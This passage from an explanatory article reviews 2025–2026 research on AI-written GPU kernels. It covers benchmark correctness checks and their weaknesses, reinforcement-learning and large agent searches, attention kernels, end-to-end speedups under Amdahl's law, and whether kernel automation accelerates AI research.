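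A stricter tolerance would not have solved all these problems. Zhang and colleagues used 0.001, because adding a million numbers in a different order can produce errors above 0.0001 even in a correct kernel. When they tried 0.0001, GPT-5.5's pass rate on single-operation tasks fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x because the stricter rule mostly removed slow kernels. But 0.001 is too loose for the softmax task. Even with the input values tripled, no output in a row of 65,536 would be much above 0.00005, so a kernel that returned zeros would pass.

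The TF32 correction may also be too harsh. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises programs that leave matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library, which may have happened in one of their examples. GPT-5.5 left the matrix product in a chain of five operations to the library and fused the other four. They estimate that the reference took about 0.8 milliseconds for the product and 0.15 for the rest. The generated program ran at 0.21 times the reference's speed, which implies about 4.5 milliseconds. They attribute the poor result to fusion saving little time when the matrix product takes most of the time, but that would make the two programs about equally fast. A possible explanation is that TF32 was on for the reference and off for the generated program, though anyone using the program could turn it on for both.

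A separate test avoided this problem by running both sides in BF16, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 then averaged speedups over PyTorch of 0.90x on single operations, 1.63x on chains and 1.12x on whole models. Its kernels were correct less often, on 84.5% of the chains instead of 99%, and the PyTorch reference did not use torch.compile. Still, a model could beat default PyTorch when both used the same 16-bit format, at least where there were operations to fuse.

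The study's averages are weak evidence of what a search can achieve, because the models never saw test results or revised their code. Zhang and colleagues expected feedback to improve both correctness and speed. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5.

### Tests of the correctness check

Two other studies in 2026 looked at whether the usual correctness check catches faulty kernels. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) used fuzzing, which runs a program on many randomly generated inputs, to test 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct, and nine had planted bugs of a kind that language models make. The fuzzer varied the input sizes and number formats and compared each result with a 64-bit calculation. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all the correct ones.

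One of the bugs appeared only at some input sizes. A softmax kernel handled each row in a block of fixed width and filled the unused places with 0 instead of minus infinity. Because e⁰ is 1, each unused place added 1 to the total. The answer was wrong with three columns. With 256 columns there were no unused places and the answer was right, so a test at only that size would miss the bug.

Sarkar also reports that a fixed-size check passed all nine faulty kernels. This is harder to accept because one of them omits a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a common activation function, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, far outside KernelBench's original tolerance. Sarkar planted the bugs, so the study cannot measure how often models make them.

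Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 model-written kernels from a public set of training examples. The original system had accepted and timed all of them. Shah and Shrestha applied up to ten checks to each kernel, covering unusual inputs, other sizes, other number formats and repeated runs. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. In 39.5%, they found a problem that would be a fault at any tolerance, such as a crash or a different answer on each run.

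Most of the 39.5% came from a single check, and without it the figure falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha put infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) into the inputs and required the kernel to return them wherever PyTorch did. A kernel that replaces a NaN with an ordinary number can hide a failure during training, but it may still be right on every normal input.

KernelBench's original test accepted 1,487 kernels that failed Shah and Shrestha's checks and rejected only 14 that passed them. With the tolerance tightened to 0.0001, it still accepted 1,263 of the kernels they rejected, so most of the disagreement came from what the tests checked rather than how closely they compared the numbers. Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be broken, eight to depend on the tolerance and seven to be outside the scope of the audit.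 One matrix multiplication kernel with a recorded speedup of 4.04x wrote its output to the same memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

Shah and Shrestha found fewer problems in CUDA kernels from Sakana's archive. These are closer to the Stanford kernels because they perform KernelBench's single operations. All 213 failed when the precision checks were included, mainly because Sakana's system had written them only for FP32. Without those checks, 43 kernels (20.2%) still had a fault. Of these, 37 failed at other input sizes, and only one returned wrong values when the inputs changed but their size stayed the same.

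## AI-written kernels since then and the automation of AI research

Ouyang and colleagues thought better kernels could come from training models to write them or from searching with more computation. Other researchers have since tried both, and some have measured how much the resulting kernels speed up complete AI systems.

### Training a model to write kernels

In July 2025, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. They needed only tasks and an automatic test, not a collection of good kernels like the one the Stanford group had set out to build. They started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and trained it on 180 tasks from KernelBench's first two levels.

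An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. The model had four turns at each task and saw test results after each turn. Since a failed draft can lead to a fast kernel later, the reward for a turn also included a share of the scores that followed:

reward for turn t = S_t + 0.4 × S_(t+1) + 0.16 × S_(t+2) + …

Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct but runs at half PyTorch's speed, the third is twice as fast as PyTorch, and the fourth fails. The scores are 0, 0.8, 2.3 and 0. The reward for the first turn is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.69, even though its kernel failed.

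Baronio and colleagues tested the trained model, Kevin, on 100 tasks it had not seen, with 16 separate runs of eight turns each per task. Taking the best run for each task, Kevin wrote a correct kernel for 82% of tasks and QwQ-32B for 56%. Kevin's mean speedup, counting failed tasks as zero, was 1.10x, compared with 0.53x for QwQ-32B and 0.78x for OpenAI's o4-mini. Much of Kevin's result came from choosing the best of 16 runs, since its average run reached only 0.40x.

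With a fixed budget, extra turns of revision helped more than extra parallel runs. This is some evidence against the Stanford group's view that revising a single kernel explores too little, although their search also built on kernels from earlier rounds.

### Larger searches

Many of the strongest results of 2026 came from searches that left the model unchanged. Several used SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark of 235 problems that Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia took from 124 AI models. They wanted to reward kernels for approaching the limits of the hardware instead of for beating other software. If t_k is the kernel's time, t_b the baseline's and t_sol the shortest time the hardware allows, the score is

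(t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol)).

If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 10 milliseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 4 milliseconds scores 0.75, and one that takes 1 millisecond scores 1.

On 11 November 2026 an Amazon system was first on three of the benchmark's four public leaderboards. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline on the 209 problems those leaderboards cover. The baseline is an optimised PyTorch version that Nvidia has not released. The Amazon group estimates that it is about 2.1 times as fast as torch.compile, so it is much harder to beat than the default PyTorch code used in most of the Stanford comparisons.

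The average speedup was 9.19x on problems with very low-precision number formats, for which few ready-made kernels exist. Two kernels were slower than the baseline, and plain matrix multiplication was among the operations furthest from the hardware limit.

The system ran over a thousand agents at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem it kept an archive of every correct kernel, with its timings and the kernel it came from. A controlling model read the archive, chose a kernel to start from, and described one change for each free agent to try. Each agent wrote and timed its new version, and separate programs checked whether it was correct.

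The archive also kept slow kernels, which sometimes proved useful. In one problem, a layer of a language model, an agent replaced the attention code in a kernel that ran at 9.71x the baseline's speed, and the new version ran at only 1.52x. Later agents repaired the new attention code and moved it into the best kernel at the time, which then reached 13.97x. Further changes raised that to 27.36x. A search that kept only its fastest kernels would probably have dropped the new code.

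Early in the run, agents queued for GPUs that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code was compiling. The Amazon group moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, and the number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold. In a separate test, the controlling model beat a search with fixed rules on 35 of 38 problems in equal time, but on only 15 with an equal number of attempts. Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits such a search, but they have not tested this by changing the number of agents.

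The model may matter more than the specialised system built around it. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent a goal, a few rules and a GPU, but no kernel-writing tools or instructions on how to search. The agent's kernels were faster than open-source libraries on eight of ten operations. On tasks with one input size, they were also slightly faster than those the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote inside a specialised kernel-writing system. The specialised system still helped when a kernel had to handle many sizes.

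### Attention

Attention was the May 2025 post's weakest result, at 9% of PyTorch's speed. Less than a year later, in *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent at Nvidia for seven days to write an attention kernel for the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. The agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. In 16-bit precision, the final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the latest open-source version, and up to 3.5% faster than the kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library, though some of the differences were within measurement noise.

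The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code, so it could build on an expert design. When Chen, Peng and colleagues timed the Nvidia kernel themselves, it ran at 1.18 times the speed of the best open-source library. Their own agent, which had to write attention without seeing existing code, reached only 0.77 times.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attention kernel for the B200 that covers a wider range of uses and was on average 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 over 124 test cases. Compared with the fastest available kernel for each case, including cuDNN's, it was on average 1.07 times as fast, and it was at least as fast in 63 cases. cuDNN was still faster at processing long prompts with ordinary dense attention, a common job in language models.

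A person guided this agent with short questions but wrote none of the code. At one point the agent concluded that a shortage of registers limited one case to 0.84 times the speed of the human-written kernel. When the person asked whether the limit was real, the agent found a way to reach about 0.95 times. The same group had earlier built an autonomous agent that had far more documentation and analysis tools but stalled at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3 on an older chip. The guided agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same test, though it had a two-day head start and the researchers ran each agent only once.

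*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, a report on a 2026 kernel-writing contest entry, also found that fully autonomous agents produced slower kernels than agents with expert help.

The gains over expert code are usually small. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 1.6% over expert libraries across 22 configurations of attention, matrix multiplication and other operations. The gains were larger on grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory by sharing data between parts of the calculation, where one series of runs ended about 15% ahead of the expert library and another about 29% ahead. Each run in a series was meant to improve on the previous run's kernel and could use a store of hardware techniques tested in earlier runs.

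### From benchmarks to working systems

METR had warned in February 2025 that beating plain PyTorch falls far short of doing a kernel engineer's job. Companies now aim their tools at more realistic settings. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026), for example, describes an agent that looks for bottlenecks in a running model-serving system as well as in individual kernels.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by many of the researchers behind the November attention kernel, is the most direct test of such use. It compares AI-written kernels with those in production software such as vLLM, which companies use to run language models, on 384 tasks from 47 model architectures. The researchers had five agents write kernels for the operations in 11 of the models, then put the kernels into the complete models and ran real requests.

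When tested separately, the kernels of four agents were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production ones, depending on the agent and the type of task. But each agent had supplied two sets of kernels for each of the 11 models, and only 22 of these 110 sets ran correctly without changes. Most failures with a known cause were crashes on input sizes that the separate tests had not covered, or conflicts with the compiler. Some kernels passed every separate test but still ruined the model's output, including that of one image generator, which produced only texture.

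The researchers then removed the faulty kernels and timed the models again. The average speedup for each set of kernels was between 0.96x and 1.25x. An object-detection model ran up to 2.2 times as fast, while language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

Separate tests also didn't reliably show which agent was best. On whole layers, Claude Code's kernels averaged a 4.74x speedup, compared with 3.05x for KDA, a system that uses the same Claude model but adds planning and review. Yet after the repairs, all 11 models worked with KDA's kernels, and only six worked with Claude Code's.

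### How much one fast kernel helps

Even a kernel that works perfectly speeds up only its own part of a program. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s),

where p is the share of running time affected and s is the speedup of that part. If LayerNorm took 5% of a model's running time, the Stanford kernel's speedup of 4.84x would cut the total to 0.95 + 0.05/4.84 = 0.96 of what it was, a saving of about 4%. An infinitely fast LayerNorm would save only 5%.

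Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares in September 2026. They first had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 single-operation tasks in 16-bit precision. It produced 22 kernels that were faster than both default PyTorch and torch.compile, with a median speedup of 1.235x. The researchers then recorded where real models spend their time, treating matrix multiplication, attention and convolution as already optimal and most of the remaining calculation as open to improvement.

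| Workload | Already optimal | Open to improvement | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, running | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, running | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Recommendation model, running | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |
| Recommendation model, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |

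The estimated savings for language models are probably too high. All five estimates match a calculation using a 41.7% kernel success rate and a 1.552x speedup, the results Agarwal and colleagues got on recommendation tasks. With the 37% success rate and 1.235x speedup they took from KernelBench, the language-model savings fall to between 0.6% and 1.2%.

On the other hand, assuming that matrix multiplication and attention are already optimal is too strict. The Nvidia agent's attention kernel beat cuDNN in some cases. If these two operations take 80% of running time, making them 3% faster saves 2.3% of the total, more than any of the corrected estimates for language models.

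AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that the Stanford group cited, produced a gain of this kind. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the system had made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel would have taken about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the blocks into which the kernel divides each matrix. Because this left the kernel's arithmetic unchanged, it could not make the results wrong. The work took days, compared with months for engineers.

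### Faster kernels and faster research

Automating kernel writing could be a step towards automating AI research, because AI companies have limited computing power and few kernel experts. A search can find faster kernels without those experts, and a computer can check the results. Faster kernels let a company run more experiments on the same chips, and some of those experiments may lead to better models that write better kernels. AlphaEvolve, which ran on Gemini models, completed part of this loop by speeding up the training of their successors. Its developers called the gains moderate and said each turn of the loop took months.

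A 1% cut in training time is a small contribution to that loop. Saving people's time may matter more. For example, the KernelBench post describes an imaginary researcher who needed weeks of kernel work to test an idea. None of these studies measured how often AI-written kernels remove such a delay.

Sceptics reply that kernel writing is unusually easy to automate because it has a clear test. A kernel must match a known answer, and a faster one is better. Much research has no known answer to match, and people may disagree about which result matters. Even for kernels, the test has proved easy to get wrong, as *KernelBench-Verified* and the failures inside complete models showed.

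AlphaEvolve has the same restriction. Its developers said its main limitation is that it needs an automatic test, and noted that people can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences.

Even research with a clear test may be slow and expensive to check. Timing a compiled kernel takes a fraction of a second, while testing a training method requires training a model. The Amazon search depended on making many reliable measurements quickly, and a search for training methods would get far fewer for the same money. The models would then need to choose their experiments much more carefully than kernel searches have required.
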